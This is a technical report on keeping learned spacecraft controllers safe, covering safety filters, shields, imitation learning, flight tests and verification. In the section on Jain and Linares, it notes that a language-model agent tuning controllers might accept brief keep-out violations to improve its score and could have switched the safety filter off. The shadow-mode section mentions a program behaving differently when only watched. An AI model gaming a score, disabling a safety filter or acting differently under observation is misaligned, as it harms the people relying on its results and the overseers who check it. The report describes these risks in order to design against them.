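The team trained the inspection networks without the filter and added it only for tests with drones in a caged laboratory. A computer simulated the motion in orbit, and a drone copied it on a smaller scale, moving about 1.5 cm for each metre in orbit in the main tests. At first, the software worked only from the simulated position. With an unfiltered network in control, the simulated spacecraft circled the satellite and saw almost all of its 99 marked points within 350 seconds. With the same network and the filter on, frequent speed corrections pulled the spacecraft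 into a slightly tighter orbit. It used 10 m/s less velocity change but no longer saw every point.

The team tested the filter itself by replacing the network with a conventional controller that steered straight at the satellite. The filter stopped the simulated craft at the 10 m collision boundary, but the drone followed the craft imperfectly and strayed inside. When the team then gave the filter the drone's measured position, both the simulated craft and the drone crossed the boundary. They stayed close to it because a barrier condition pushes a craft back out once it is inside. But 10 m is the sum of the two spacecraft's radii, so in orbit even a slight crossing could mean a collision. Dunlap and colleagues suggest using a filter that allows for disturbances.

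The network also kept adjusting its thrust in response to noise in the real measurements, and drifted off course. The drone came so close to the laboratory wall that a separate filter, built for the drone's own motion, had to turn it away. This happened even with the spacecraft filter on, because the wall was not among its limits. The drone tests showed how the software handles noisy data, but the orbital motion was still simulated and every run began from the same position.

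### Training behind the filter

A filter added only in flight can disrupt what the network learned to do, as it did when the inspection network missed some of its points. Engineers can instead keep the filter on during training, so that the network learns to work within the limits. This also protects any real hardware used in training. But the network may come to depend on the filter.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, investigated this by training 880 networks, some with filters and some without. In the docking tasks, a 12 kg craft started at rest 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforced speed limits. For each arrangement, the team trained ten networks with different random seeds (starting values for the training program's random choices), then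 tested each network 100 times with the filter on and off. The table shows the results for one training method and one type of filter, implicit switching.

| Docking task | Penalty for triggering the filter | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

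In the two-dimensional task without a penalty for triggering the filter, success fell from 92% to 34% when the team removed the filter. A network can become dependent on the filter because it still receives the reward for docking safely when the filter replaces its dangerous commands. Subtracting a little reward each time the filter stepped in made dependence less likely but did not eliminate it. Dependence also varied with the random seed, so one network working without the filter doesn't show that another will.

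A network that depends on its filter can still dock as long as the filter works. But the servicer then has only one layer of protection, and a wrong speed reading or a weak thruster can make that layer fail. Engineers can check for dependence by testing each trained network in simulation with the filter off.

Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by training without a filter and penalising violations. When the training itself must be safe, they recommend combining a filter with a penalty. Explicit switching was the best type of filter for training, as it intervenes late and so lets the network gather varied experience. The best filter for flight may be different, because optimisation-based filters did best in the 2021 comparison.

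A success rate measured with the filter on can also hide how much the controller relies on it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studies networks that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, on standard tasks such as balancing a pendulum. When the researchers fixed the waiting time, the filter intervened on 80.6% of steps in the pendulum task.

Training behind a filter gets more complicated as the number of limits grows. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) gave a network control of an inspecting craft's thrust and attitude. Their filter enforced nine limits on position, speed, attitude, temperature and power. When no command satisfied them all, the filter could exceed some at a penalty. The team also tried running the filter more often than the network, because a craft can cross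 a limit between the network's decisions.

### Removing unsafe choices first

A shield removes unsafe commands before the network chooses, so the choice needs no correction afterwards. It is easiest to build when the network picks from a fixed list. For example, a servicer that can apply full thrust forwards, full thrust backwards or none along each of three axes, one of which points at the target, has 27 possible combinations. In the earlier braking example, the servicer closes at 1 m/s and full thrust gives 0.02 m/s². At 100 m from the keep-out zone, the barrier condition rules out full thrust towards the target, so the shield removes nine combinations and leaves 18. At 40 m, only the nine that brake at full thrust remain.

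With a shield, the craft always carries out the command the network chose, so the training data match what happened. But the shield has to check every option at every step. Ten levels of thrust per axis instead of three would give 1,000 combinations, and a thruster that can be set to any level has infinitely many possible settings. Hamilton and colleagues describe shields but tested only filters, which they consider suitable for more problems and easier to scale up. The network could also come to depend on the shield, because it can't learn to avoid dangerous commands if it has never tried them.

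### Copying a careful controller

In imitation learning, a network learns to copy another controller, called the expert. This is useful when the expert is reliable but too slow for a spacecraft's computer. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues, 2026) uses a model predictive controller as the expert. This type of controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The servicing spacecraft needed a new command every 100 milliseconds, but the expert sometimes took as long as 125 milliseconds.

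Meinert and colleagues built safety into three stages:

1. The expert obeyed barrier conditions, so the 81,027 examples that the network first learned from were safe.
2. In later training, the network incurred a penalty for breaking those conditions as well as for departing from the expert's commands.
3. In flight, a barrier filter corrected any errors that remained.

Later training also included simulated flights in which the network gradually took over from the expert. These flights exposed the network to the results of its own mistakes, which the expert's flights would never contain.

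In the test, a simulated servicer at 400 km altitude flew around a keep-out zone with a 10 m radius, then approached to 2.3 m from the target's centre, staying within 3° of the corridor's axis. A network that only copied the expert, without a filter, left the corridor and failed to settle at its stopping points. The complete design stayed within the limits but took a slightly longer path than the expert. It needed at most 17.8 milliseconds per command on a PC and 32.8 milliseconds on an off-the-shelf microcontroller.

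In another run, the team put the same kind of filter on a simple conventional controller designed without any zones. This controller also stayed safe, but it slid along the edge of the safe set and needed large corrections. The filter thus provided the safety, while training reduced how much the filter had to correct. Over 50 simulated flights, networks trained with the barrier penalty needed smaller corrections than those trained only to imitate.

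### Letting the adaptive layer change only the settings

A more restrictive design prevents adaptive software from commanding the thrusters directly. In *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, a conventional planner produces every command. A layer above it adjusts, within fixed bounds, settings such as how much weight the planner gives to avoiding an obstacle. This layer is simpler than the title suggests, since a search program chose the initial settings by running many simulations and hand-written rules adjust them in flight.

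The researchers tested the design in a simulator based on the game Kerbal Space Program. Their craft had to come within 5 m of a target while keeping more than 10 m from a hostile guard. It succeeded in 940 of 1,000 runs, ran out of time in 44, and lost to the guard in 16. In a smaller comparison, with 25 runs for each controller, the design succeeded in 18 runs (72%) and a similar planner with fixed settings succeeded in 15 (60%). A difference of three runs is too small to show that adapting the settings helped. It is also unclear why the design's success rate was 94% in the larger test but 72% in this one.

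Software that can only change settings can still switch off a limit if one of those settings controls it. In this design, the rules give the keep-out zone a weight of zero if the path to the target is clear. If the planner cannot find a solution, the rules cut the weight to half, then to 30%, and finally remove the zone. This may make sense in a game against a pursuer, but a servicer near a working satellite would need some limits that no setting can relax.

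### A language model that designs the controller

A language model can also help build a controller without operating the spacecraft. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to run an agent that does part of an engineer's job. The agent reads a description of the problem and the results so far, changes settings in the code that trains a control network, runs the code and repeats. It cannot edit the simulated physics, the keep-out zone or the scoring. The agent works on the ground, and only the finished network would fly. Jain and Linares contrast this with research that puts language models in the control loop.

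In the docking task, a 500 kg craft started 40 to 110 m from the target's centre, on the far side of a keep-out sphere with a radius of 5 m. It had to fly around the sphere to a docking point 3 m from its surface. Networks received a score, with lower being better:

score = d + 10v

Here d is the average final distance from the docking point in metres, and v is the average fraction of the flight spent inside the zone. Spending one 10-second step of a 40-minute flight inside the zone adds no more to the score than missing the docking point by about 4 cm. An agent that only minimised the score might therefore allow brief violations to improve accuracy. Jain and Linares prevent this with a separate test, which a network passes only if it never enters the zone and docks in at least 80% of trials.

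The agent found passing settings within 23 experiments. To rule out luck, the researchers trained ten more networks with the most reliable settings and new random seeds. Their average score was 0.38, and none entered the zone.

For comparison, another program picked settings at random for 24 networks, including whether the safety filter was on. More than half had the filter off, and all of those entered the zone. The networks with the filter on all stayed out, but none learned to dock.

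Jain and Linares call the filter "a soft assurance, not a guarantee" because a poor network can still miss the dock, which would be a mission failure rather than a safety failure. A more serious weakness is that the filter checks only two steps, or 20 seconds, ahead. At 0.2 m/s, the craft covers 4 m in that time, but with 2 newtons of thrust along its line of approach, it needs 50 seconds and 5 m to stop. The craft may therefore start braking too late unless the filter's safety margin makes up the difference. The agent kept the filter on throughout its search but could have switched it off, so the separate test was an essential safeguard.

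### Planning inside a learned simulator

*GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (Eddy, Ward and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) describes a trained network that predicts the next sensor readings from camera images, measurements of the craft's motion and a proposed command. A conventional planner chooses the commands. It uses this world model to evaluate 128 command sequences, then averages them, giving more weight to the most promising ones. It carries out the first eight steps of the averaged sequence and then plans again.

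Eddy and colleagues simulated a 12-tonne capsule approaching eight ports on the International Space Station. They trained a world model on data that included approaches to five of the ports, and trained a reinforcement-learning controller on the same five for comparison. A run counted as a success if the capsule came within 1 m of the port and never touched the station. They report a success rate of 53% for the world model and 29% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better when the capsule also had to arrive with acceptable speed, attitude and turning rate.

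| Result | World model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 m and no contact, all eight ports | 53% | 29% |
| Within 1 m and no contact, five training ports | 61% | 36% |
| Within 1 m and no contact, three new ports | 40% | 17% |
| All docking conditions met within 1 m, training ports | 13% | 36% |
| All docking conditions met within 10 cm, training ports | 3% | 11% |
| Collision with the station, training ports | 39% | 35% |
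| Collision with the station, new ports | 60% | 36% |

With the world model, every run in both groups of ports ended with the capsule either coming within 1 m of the port without touching anything or hitting the station. The reinforcement-learning controller avoided some collisions only because it never got close. At two of the new ports, it left the 750 m test area in 88% of runs, so its lower collision rate there is not evidence of a safer approach.

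No separate safety filter checked the planner's commands. If each step lasted 0.05 seconds, as in the simulation, the planner looked only 3.2 seconds ahead. Full thrust along one axis can slow the capsule by only about 0.4 m/s in that time, so a collision might not show up in the plan until it was too late to stop. Eddy and colleagues blame much of the poor final alignment on planner settings they spent little time tuning, and expect better tuning to reduce collisions too.

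The world model was better at detecting something unfamiliar. Of 45 simulated approaches, 20 included a second capsule docked at the station, which was absent from the model's training data. A detector that compared the model's predictions with the camera images classified 98% of the approaches correctly. The team set the detector's threshold using 25 normal approaches, apparently the same ones included in the test, so the figure may be optimistic. The planner did not use these warnings, although Eddy and colleagues suggest that it could slow down or change course when the model becomes uncertain.

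### Learned controllers that have flown

Learned controllers have also flown in space, in jobs where a mistake could do only limited harm. On 30 October 2025, a team from the University of Würzburg let a network trained by reinforcement learning turn the small satellite InnoCube to a chosen attitude. The first test lasted about nine minutes. The network commanded only the reaction wheels, so an error could have pointed the satellite the wrong way but not driven it towards another spacecraft. The team used InnoCube's conventional attitude controller for comparison.

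On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory used reinforcement learning to control an Astrobee robot inside the International Space Station. The network controlled both position and attitude, which is closer to a servicing spacecraft's task than controlling attitude alone. But Astrobee moves slowly and has its own protections, and astronauts can stop it by hand.

In 2025, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone reported another Astrobee experiment, in which the network only suggested a path. A conventional planner used the suggestion as a starting point and enforced the safety limits itself. The suggestions cut the number of rounds of calculation the planner needed by 60% in cases that involved rotation and by 50% in cases with obstacles like those in the training data. With this arrangement, a poor suggestion mainly adds computing time, because the planner still has to find a path that satisfies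 the limits before the robot moves.

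## How is new software confined and tried out before it gets control?

The network that suggested paths to Astrobee's planner could not move the robot by itself. Engineers often give new software that little authority or less at first, then increase it as they gather evidence. The table lists six steps, though few missions go through all of them.

| Step | What the program can affect | What engineers learn |
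|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Nothing outside a computer on the ground | Whether it does its job in a modelled world |
| Ground rig | Test hardware in a laboratory | Whether it works with real processors, sensors and motors |
| Isolated computer in flight | Its own processor, and some of the vehicle's power and heat | Whether it runs in orbit without crashing |
| Shadow mode | The same as on an isolated computer | What it would have commanded, given live flight data |
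| Limited control with a stop command | Part of the vehicle's motion, or all of it for a set time | How the vehicle responds to its commands |
| Full control | Everything within the operating envelope | How it performs over a whole mission |

After tests in the simulator and on the ground rig, the program moves to the isolated computer aboard the vehicle. From then on it could damage the vehicle, so the sandbox has to work in flight.

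### Guest software on Astrobee

NASA takes outside researchers' software through most of these steps on Astrobee. *Astrobee*, by Alexandrov, Barlow and colleagues, reports more than 90 sessions with these researchers, whom NASA calls guest scientists. A guest scientist first runs a program in a simulator of the robot and the space station, then on one of three ground robots, which NASA built from the same parts as those in orbit. All new code runs on a ground robot before NASA sends it to orbit.

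For tests of movement, a ground robot floats on a cushion of carbon dioxide above a granite table 1.2 m square, where it can slide in two directions and turn about one axis. The floating base adds weight, which changes as the gas runs out, so a controller tuned on the table will not be perfectly tuned for the station. Another rig, which NASA closed in 2021, could move the robot in all three directions and turn it about all three axes, but it used its own motors while the robot's fans stayed off. The robot therefore first uses its fans to move freely in all six ways on the station.

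#### Three processors

Astrobee's designers divided its software among three main processors. The low-level processor runs the control code, which calculates settings for 12 air nozzles 62.5 times a second. The mid-level processor runs vision and most of the other flight software. Guest programs normally run on the high-level processor, which also manages less critical equipment such as the touch screen. If a guest program freezes or uses all of its processor's time, the control code can keep running.

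A guest program can still move the robot by sending requests to the flight software. A supervising program filters these requests by their source and the robot's current mode. The mobility program then rejects any path that comes too close to a keep-out zone. Engineers define these zones for each activity, along with keep-in zones that the robot must not leave.

The mobility program also monitors the flight and makes the robot brake and hold its position if it strays too far from its path (25 cm in one setting for the station). If the estimate of the robot's position or speed is lost, braking could make things worse, so the program closes the nozzles and lets the robot drift. Drifting is tolerable for a padded robot in a room, but a servicer would need to be on a passively safe path first.

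Astrobee can also build a map of obstacles from its depth camera and stop before it hits one. In an early test on the station, it stopped when an astronaut moved into its path. But operators don't use the mapping program in ordinary station flights, because it needs a lot of computing, the robot is slow compared with astronauts, and operators check beforehand that the path is clear. Alexandrov and colleagues say the same program checks paths against the zones, so it is unclear how much of the onboard zone check remains in those flights. The ground control software has its own zone check, but it applies to moves that an operator enters, not to those a guest program requests on board.

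#### Safety without software

These gaps are less serious than they seem, because Astrobee's designers decided early on not to rely on software to protect the crew or the station. This meant adding more hardware protection, but it also made guest code easier to accept. NASA doesn't class Astrobee's software as safety-critical, so many of its requirements for verifying code are looser.

The safety analysis assumes that the robot flies out of control at full thrust. On its longest straight path, from the far end of the Columbus laboratory to the windows of the Japanese module, it could reach about 2.1 m/s. At that speed, a 10 kg robot carries about 22 joules of energy. Alexandrov and colleagues found that it would hit a window with a force of less than 2,700 newtons, which could crack the inner protective pane but not the panes that hold in the air. The robot also would not break through an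 aluminium panel 1.6 mm thick, which the engineers used as the worst case for the station's structure. They could not rule out every injury to an astronaut who runs into the robot, so the station programme formally accepted that risk.

A lower speed limit protects the inner pane too. The panes had passed tests at 556 newtons, the force of an astronaut pushing off. Engineers mounted single foam bumpers on an air-cushioned sled and launched it at a metal plate with rubber bands to find out how fast the robot could hit a pane without exceeding that force. The fastest test that passed was at 53 cm/s, so they set the robot to cut its thrust at 50 cm/s. A 10 kg robot with the 0.6 newtons of thrust given in the design requirements would reach that speed after about 8 seconds and 2 m. The cutoff uses a separate unit with its own camera, rangefinder and accelerometer. If the cutoff fails, the 2.1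 m/s analysis still applies.

People provide further protection. An astronaut can grab the robot or press the terminate button on its body. Operators on the ground monitor every flight, although the radio link drops out for a few seconds to tens of minutes at a time. Before a long gap, they may tell the robot to float in place or return to its dock.

Most of this wouldn't work for a servicer. A runaway vehicle's energy is its thrust times the distance over which it accelerates. If 7 newtons of thrust pushed a servicer towards its target for 300 m, it would arrive with about 2,100 joules, almost 100 times Astrobee's worst case. Foam bumpers won't absorb that, so a servicer has to rely more on its software and its choice of path.

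#### When guest code replaces the controller

Some guests have replaced Astrobee's standard controller with their own, which gives their code much more authority than a program that only requests moves. The table compares the two cases. Some entries in the last column are inferences from the robot's design.

| Protection | Guest program that requests moves | Guest code that replaces the controller |
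|---|---|---|
| Separate processor | Applies | May not apply, since the standard controller runs on the low-level processor |
| Zone check on the planned path | Applies if switched on | Covers the plan, but guest code determines how closely the robot follows it |
| Automatic stop after straying | Applies | Needs the mobility program to keep watching and the new controller to brake |
| Thrust cutoff at 50 cm/s | Applies | Applies if the guest leaves the fault handling alone |
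| Ground monitoring | Applies, apart from radio gaps | Applies, apart from radio gaps |
| Terminate button | Applies if an astronaut is nearby | Applies if an astronaut is nearby |
| Low thrust, light weight and bumpers | Apply | Apply |

Replacing the controller weakens the stop command most, because the command relies on the controller to brake the robot, and a faulty replacement might not do so. Closing the nozzles is more dependable because it requires no steering. The robot's power board can also switch off each fan unit separately.

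A guest payload that sticks out past the bumpers could hit a wall before they do, so NASA advises guests to keep payloads inside the payload bays.

### OPS-SAT, a satellite that could afford mistakes

Operators are reluctant to try unproven software on a valuable satellite, so new programs struggle to get the flight record they need to be trusted. ESA built OPS-SAT, a satellite about 30 cm long, to give such programs that record. Marszk, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Innovating ground software systems*, report that the satellite carried out 285 experiments from 134 teams between its launch in December 2019 and its re-entry in May 2024.

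A simple set of standard parts supplied OPS-SAT's power, basic radio contact and platform control. Experiments ran on a separate, more powerful computer with access to a camera, faster radios, a star tracker and small reaction wheels. According to ESA's *Fly your software in space* (2021), an experimenter's program could take control of almost any element of the satellite. ESA designed the satellite to switch itself off at the first sign of trouble, after which controllers could recover it and try again.

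A satellite used to try out new software must be able to survive being left alone. eoPortal's *OPS-SAT (Operations nanoSatellite)* lists requirements that include staying powered and within safe temperatures even while tumbling. OPS-SAT also had no thrusters and no target nearby, so a bad program could turn it the wrong way but not drive it into anything.

Experimenters could book time on a test board on the ground, and ESA sent boards to some of them. ESA checked every program before flight and ran it without full privileges. Marszk and colleagues describe five security domains, from the control network on the ground to the satellite's basic systems, each with its own safeguards. With these safeguards in place, a team could upload an experiment and have results within a day. In a security demonstration that ESA oversaw, a team from the company Thales still reached a control layer normally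 closed to experimenters.

An experiment of this kind can show that a program runs on a flight-like computer, finishes its calculations in time and handles real images. If the program controls the reaction wheels, the experiment also shows how the satellite turns in response. It gives no evidence about thrusters or motion near a target, the parts of a servicer's job where mistakes are most serious.

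### What shadow mode can show

In shadow mode, a new program receives live flight data and computes commands, but nothing carries them out. Engineers can measure how often it disagrees with the controller in charge, whether it finishes in time, and how it handles noise that no simulator included. The program can still do some harm if it shares a processor or data connection with the flight software, because it could slow that software down.

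A ground computer can also run a version of this test, away from the spacecraft. Underwood describes ASTRA, NASA software for autonomous operations that runs on both the satellite LS-1 and a matching unit on the ground. The ground unit uses telemetry that the satellite sends during radio passes. It cannot disturb the satellite, but it receives only the data that operators chose to transmit.

Astrobee's navigation software was tested in a similar way in 2019. Before the robot flew alone, an astronaut carried it around the Japanese module while the software estimated its position. An error at that stage would have put a wrong number in a log but would not have made the robot move wrongly. The robot then flew increasingly complicated manoeuvres by itself, after which an astronaut pushed it and partly covered its camera to see how it would react.

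The navigation program passed these tests, but it later drifted or lost its position often enough that operators had to reset the robot or return it to its dock. Cargo bags had covered parts of the walls in its map, and the lighting had changed. The replacement program, AstroLoc, cut the typical position error from 9.5 cm to 4.9 cm in an evaluation on data from the station. Recorded or live data suit this kind of comparison because the position a program calculates doesn't affect the camera images.

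The same is not true of a controller, because its commands change what happens next.

#### The missing response

Let x be the vehicle's state and u the command it carries out. The next state depends on both:

next state = f(x, u)

A shadow-mode record contains the state x, the old controller's command and its result, and the new controller's command, u_new. It doesn't contain f(x, u_new), the state that u_new would have produced. Engineers can estimate that state with a simulator, but then they are testing the new controller against a model again, even if the starting data are real.

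This can mislead badly. Suppose a servicer should wait at a certain distance from its target, but the old controller holds it steadily 10 m too far back. The new controller always orders a move equal to the error it measures, so in shadow mode it orders 10 m forward every time, which is the right correction.

Now suppose that its position readings arrive one cycle late. While the servicer is holding still, the old reading equals the current one, so the delay leaves no trace in the commands. Once the new controller takes over, the following happens (ignoring orbital motion):

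| Cycle | Actual position | Position the controller sees | Move it orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m too far | 10 m too far | 10 m forward |
| 1 | Correct | 10 m too far | 10 m forward |
| 2 | 10 m too close | Correct | None |
| 3 | 10 m too close | 10 m too close | 10 m back |
| 4 | Correct | 10 m too close | 10 m back |
| 5 | 10 m too far | Correct | None |

The pattern starts again in cycle 6, and the servicer swings back and forth across a range of 20 m for as long as the controller is flying the vehicle. Shadow-mode flying at that steady position would not have revealed the problem, however long it lasted, but engineers could have found it by comparing the time stamps on the readings.

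Shadow mode can also make a good controller look bad. Many controllers add up past errors to correct a small, persistent one. In shadow mode, their commands don't reduce the error, so the total keeps growing and they command increasing thrust. Engineers have to reset that total before a handover, or the vehicle may lurch when the new controller takes over.

Shadow-mode data cover only the places where the old controller took the vehicle. A new controller might approach from another side, where sunlight blinds the camera, or brake later, so that its exhaust hits the target. The data contain neither case. They also leave out other people's reactions to the new controller's actions, such as a nearby operator moving a satellite because of an unexpected burn. More shadow-mode data would not solve the separate problem of a program that behaved differently when it was only being watched.

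#### Safety software in the shadows

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) reports that in a 2026 flight, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning steered the attitude of a small satellite within a single orbit. The safety software, rather than the network, ran in shadow mode and could not overrule the network. It included run-time assurance programs, as well as watchdog programs that looked for situations outside those the network had been verified for.

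The arrangement makes some sense for an attitude test, in which a faulty safety program might have caused more trouble than the network. It can reveal false alarms and dangers that the safety programs missed. But the evidence is weaker after the first moment a program would have intervened. From then on, the satellite is on a path that the program would have changed, so the record cannot show whether the correction would have worked or how soon the program would have handed control back.

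### Limited control

Engineers eventually have to let the vehicle carry out some of the new program's commands to see how it responds. They can restrict the first attempts to small burns, short periods or places far from anything valuable, and put a separate check between the program and the vehicle.

Shield AI (2026) reports a test in which its Hivemind program planned imaging, pointing and battery use for a group of six satellites, five of them simulated. The real satellite carried out 189 of Hivemind's commands in 24 hours, after separate software from the company Sedaro had approved each one. To judge this check, engineers would also need to know how many commands it rejected and whether it was right to reject them.

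#### Remora: borrowing another company's spacecraft

The Remora mission in 2025 gave new software control of a thruster-driven vehicle. Starfish Space put its navigation and guidance programs, Cetacean and Cephalopod, on an extra computer aboard a Mira, a transfer vehicle made by Impulse Space. The Mira launched in January and finished its main job of releasing satellites before Starfish's software flew it towards another Mira left over from an earlier mission.

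The software's only sensor was a lightweight camera. It estimated the other craft's relative position from the images, calculated a path and commanded Mira's thrusters, repeating this as new images arrived. GeekWire reports that Mira closed the distance from about 100 km to roughly 1,200 m, took pictures and moved away again. Starfish's co-founder Trevor Bennett told the site that this required no operator commands. Impulse Space's *Starfish Space Completes Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity Mission in LEO* (2025) gives the closest distance as about 1,250 m.

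The two companies monitored the manoeuvres over several weeks, so their operators could presumably have ordered a stop. But neither account describes a stop command or explains which of the guest computer's commands Mira's software could have rejected, so it is unclear where Remora falls between limited and full control. If Mira carried out any burn it received, the protection came mostly from the distance, the choice of target and the people watching.

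A host vehicle can provide useful protection without evaluating the guest's plan. Mira's main thrusters could produce 176 newtons. On a 300 kg craft, a mistaken 10-second burn towards the target would add almost 6 m/s, enough to cover 1,250 m in about three and a half minutes, ignoring orbital motion. If the host's computer cut off every burn at 1 m/s, the craft would take about 20 minutes to cover that distance. The computer could also block the use of propellant that the operator had reserved for disposal, or block another burn until a set time had passed.

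Remora is good evidence that Starfish's software could steer an unfamiliar vehicle using one camera. It is weaker evidence of how often the software would succeed, since there was only one such mission and the companies kept it quiet until they had something to report. The mission also didn't get close enough for attitude and exhaust to become critical. Because the software flew on Mira, the mission couldn't test the systems that Starfish's own Otter spacecraft would need to keep itself running, such as the fault protection that later failed on Otter 24C.

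### From shadow mode to no commands at all

AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, plans to fly its Solo autonomy system in shadow mode on a spacecraft called DeepSpace-2 before giving it full control of Autonomy-1. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) quotes the company's announcement of 22 September, which says Autonomy-1 is meant to complete its "entire mission after separation without a single command from the ground". Information will flow only from the spacecraft to the Earth.

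As of early December 2026, neither flight has taken place. DeepSpace-2 is due to launch with IM-3, a Moon lander built by Intuitive Machines. *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) reports that IM-3 has been delayed until 2027, and Intuitive Machines' chief executive expects it to launch in March or April (Jspace News, *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3*, 2026). If AstroForge still wants to launch Autonomy-1 in 2027, it will have at most ten months between the two launches to collect the shadow-mode data, study them and correct Solo.

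Those data could show whether Solo reaches the same decisions as the people flying DeepSpace-2, but not how a spacecraft behaves after weeks of following Solo's decisions, because each burn affects the position, propellant and battery charge Solo has to work with later. A limited-control flight could provide some of that evidence while operators could still intervene. They would have no way to intervene on Autonomy-1, whether or not it carries a radio receiver.

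AstroForge has reason to want a spacecraft that can manage without commands, because it struggled to reach its Odin probe after launch in 2025. According to the company's *Odin't*, controllers were still dealing with ground station problems when an amateur radio operator in Germany picked up the first signal, about seven hours into the flight. A stop command would have been of little use on such a mission because it might never have arrived. An autonomous craft could have carried on, provided its software was right.

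If Solo made a mistake in deep space, AstroForge would probably lose its own spacecraft and little else. The same design would be much harder to justify for a servicer, which could damage someone else's satellite. It would also conflict with the UK regulator's requirement that an operator have the technical means to control its spacecraft at all times.

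## How do engineers show that a limit will hold?

Under ESA's guidelines, a servicer inside the keep-out zone must abort whenever it leaves the abort corridor. To show that a particular vehicle will obey this rule, engineers need computer models, flight processors, robotic rigs and finally a test burn in orbit.

### From a sentence to something testable

An engineer who tries to program this rule soon finds gaps, such as the lack of a time limit for starting the abort. At a closing speed of 5 cm/s, a servicer that takes ten seconds to react moves another 50 cm. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, collected 116 requirements from published work on space robots. The requirements often left out timing, so they had to infer it from what they knew of each mission.

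"Whenever" is also ambiguous. In a tutorial on writing requirements, NASA asks whether a similar rule applies every time a condition is true or only when it becomes true. If the abort rule applies every time, the computer may restart the abort on each cycle while the servicer is retreating but still outside the corridor. If the rule applies only at the moment of crossing, a servicer may never abort if it loses its position estimate and is already outside the corridor when it recovers it.

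NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, makes engineers settle such questions. They write each requirement in restricted English, with set places for the mode, condition, component, timing and response. FRET then translates it into temporal logic, a notation for what must be true now, next, always or eventually. The abort rule might become:

In closeRendezvous mode, whenever outsideCorridor, Servicer shall within 1 second satisfy abortStarted.

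Engineers still have to define "outsideCorridor" with numbers for position, speed, attitude and rotation.

A precisely stated limit can also be wrong. Etumi and colleagues' catalogue covers SPHERES, small robots inside the space station that could navigate only within a two-metre cube marked by beacons. The formal version of this limit requires x, y and z each to be less than 2 but sets no lower limit, so a robot outside the cube at x = −10 would satisfy it.

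Other requirements are clear but impossible to test fully. ESA's draft rules, as presented by Wolahan (2018), require a servicer to capture its target in any lighting, and engineers cannot test every possible condition. Another requirement is that navigation work in the expected lighting, which engineers can test by listing the expected conditions and trying each one.

The corridor's limits must also leave room for ordinary errors. *A Four-Steps Analysis for Safe Trajectories Assessment of RVD Missions* (Stesina, Niero and Corpino, 2026) surrounds a small satellite's planned path with a "performance tube" that allows for navigation and propulsion errors, then checks the tube with simulations. Engineers can get a quicker first estimate by calculating how uncertainty spreads along the path, as they did to set the monitoring thresholds for ATV, the cargo craft Europe used to fly to the space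 station. That calculation assumes that effects grow in proportion to errors, so engineers still have to run full simulations afterwards.

### From a model to the vehicle

Comellini and colleagues (2023) describe a sequence of tests in which real parts gradually replace simulated ones. The last column of the table gives illustrative faults.

| Stage | What is real | A fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
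| Model in the loop | Nothing: the controller and spacecraft are both models | A corridor too wide for the escape burn to work from its edge |
| Software in the loop | The flight code | Code that doesn't match the model |
| Processor in the loop | The code, on a processor like the one that will fly | An abort command delayed by a busy processor |
| Hardware in the loop | The processor, sensors and other equipment | Camera images that arrive later than the model assumed |
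| Test in orbit | The whole vehicle, away from its target | A thruster weaker than its specification |

Thales Alenia Space generates its flight code automatically from the model, then repeats the model's tests on the code to see whether the results agree. On the hardware bench, one computer simulates the spacecraft's motion and feeds the sensors signals that match it. The flight computer processes the sensors' measurements and sends its thruster commands back to the simulation.

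Robotic rigs, such as ESA's 33 m rail and Thales Alenia Space's ROBY in Cannes, add real images of a mock-up to the tests. Some rigs suit only part of the approach, so a team may need several. To test contact and capture, engineers can float the vehicles on a cushion of gas, as NASA does with Astrobee's ground robots.

Engineers do this work in stages marked by design reviews. By the preliminary design review, they usually have model results to support their performance figures. Validation, which includes large simulation campaigns and failure cases, ends with the critical design review. Engineers then complete the ground verification with bench tests of the flight software and equipment.

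ESA's guidelines also require operators to test every safety function in orbit before normal operations begin. Comellini and colleagues say these tests should include the avoidance burn, performed before the servicer enters the approach zone. A burn outside that zone can show that the thrusters and software work together, but not how the servicer would detect a corridor violation a few metres from its target.

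### Breaking things on purpose

Engineers also inject failures into these tests. In the model and software stages, they raise false warning flags and check that the servicer switches to the right mode. Larger simulations cover a failed thruster, loss of navigation and an avoidance burn from an abnormal starting position, as well as the recovery afterwards.

When two failures occur together, the response to one can block the response to the other. Comellini and colleagues require the servicer to make an avoidance burn before it enters safe mode. Suppose a fault triggers safe mode, which turns off the thrusters, just as a corridor violation triggers an abort, which needs them. If the software handles safe mode first, the avoidance burn never happens. Both responses would pass if tested separately, so engineers would find the problem only by testing the two events together.

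### ClearSpace-1's simulations

Monte Carlo testing repeats a simulated approach many times with randomly varied conditions. For the VESPA version of ClearSpace-1, Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the lighting, the spacecraft's mass and balance, and the sensor and thruster errors. Their model also included flexible parts, sloshing propellant and disturbances to the orbit.

| Part of the mission | Result |
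|---|---|
| Closing in from a distance | No path entered the approach zone (radius 1 km) unintentionally |
| Flying around the target | Every path stayed inside the approach zone and outside the keep-out zone (radius 6 m) |
| Final approach | The servicer kept control in every run and stayed well inside the abort corridor |
| Abort with one failed thruster | A series of burns took the servicer away, and it kept drifting clear |
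| Cancel | The servicer returned to its holding point, or drifted away if the stopping burn failed |

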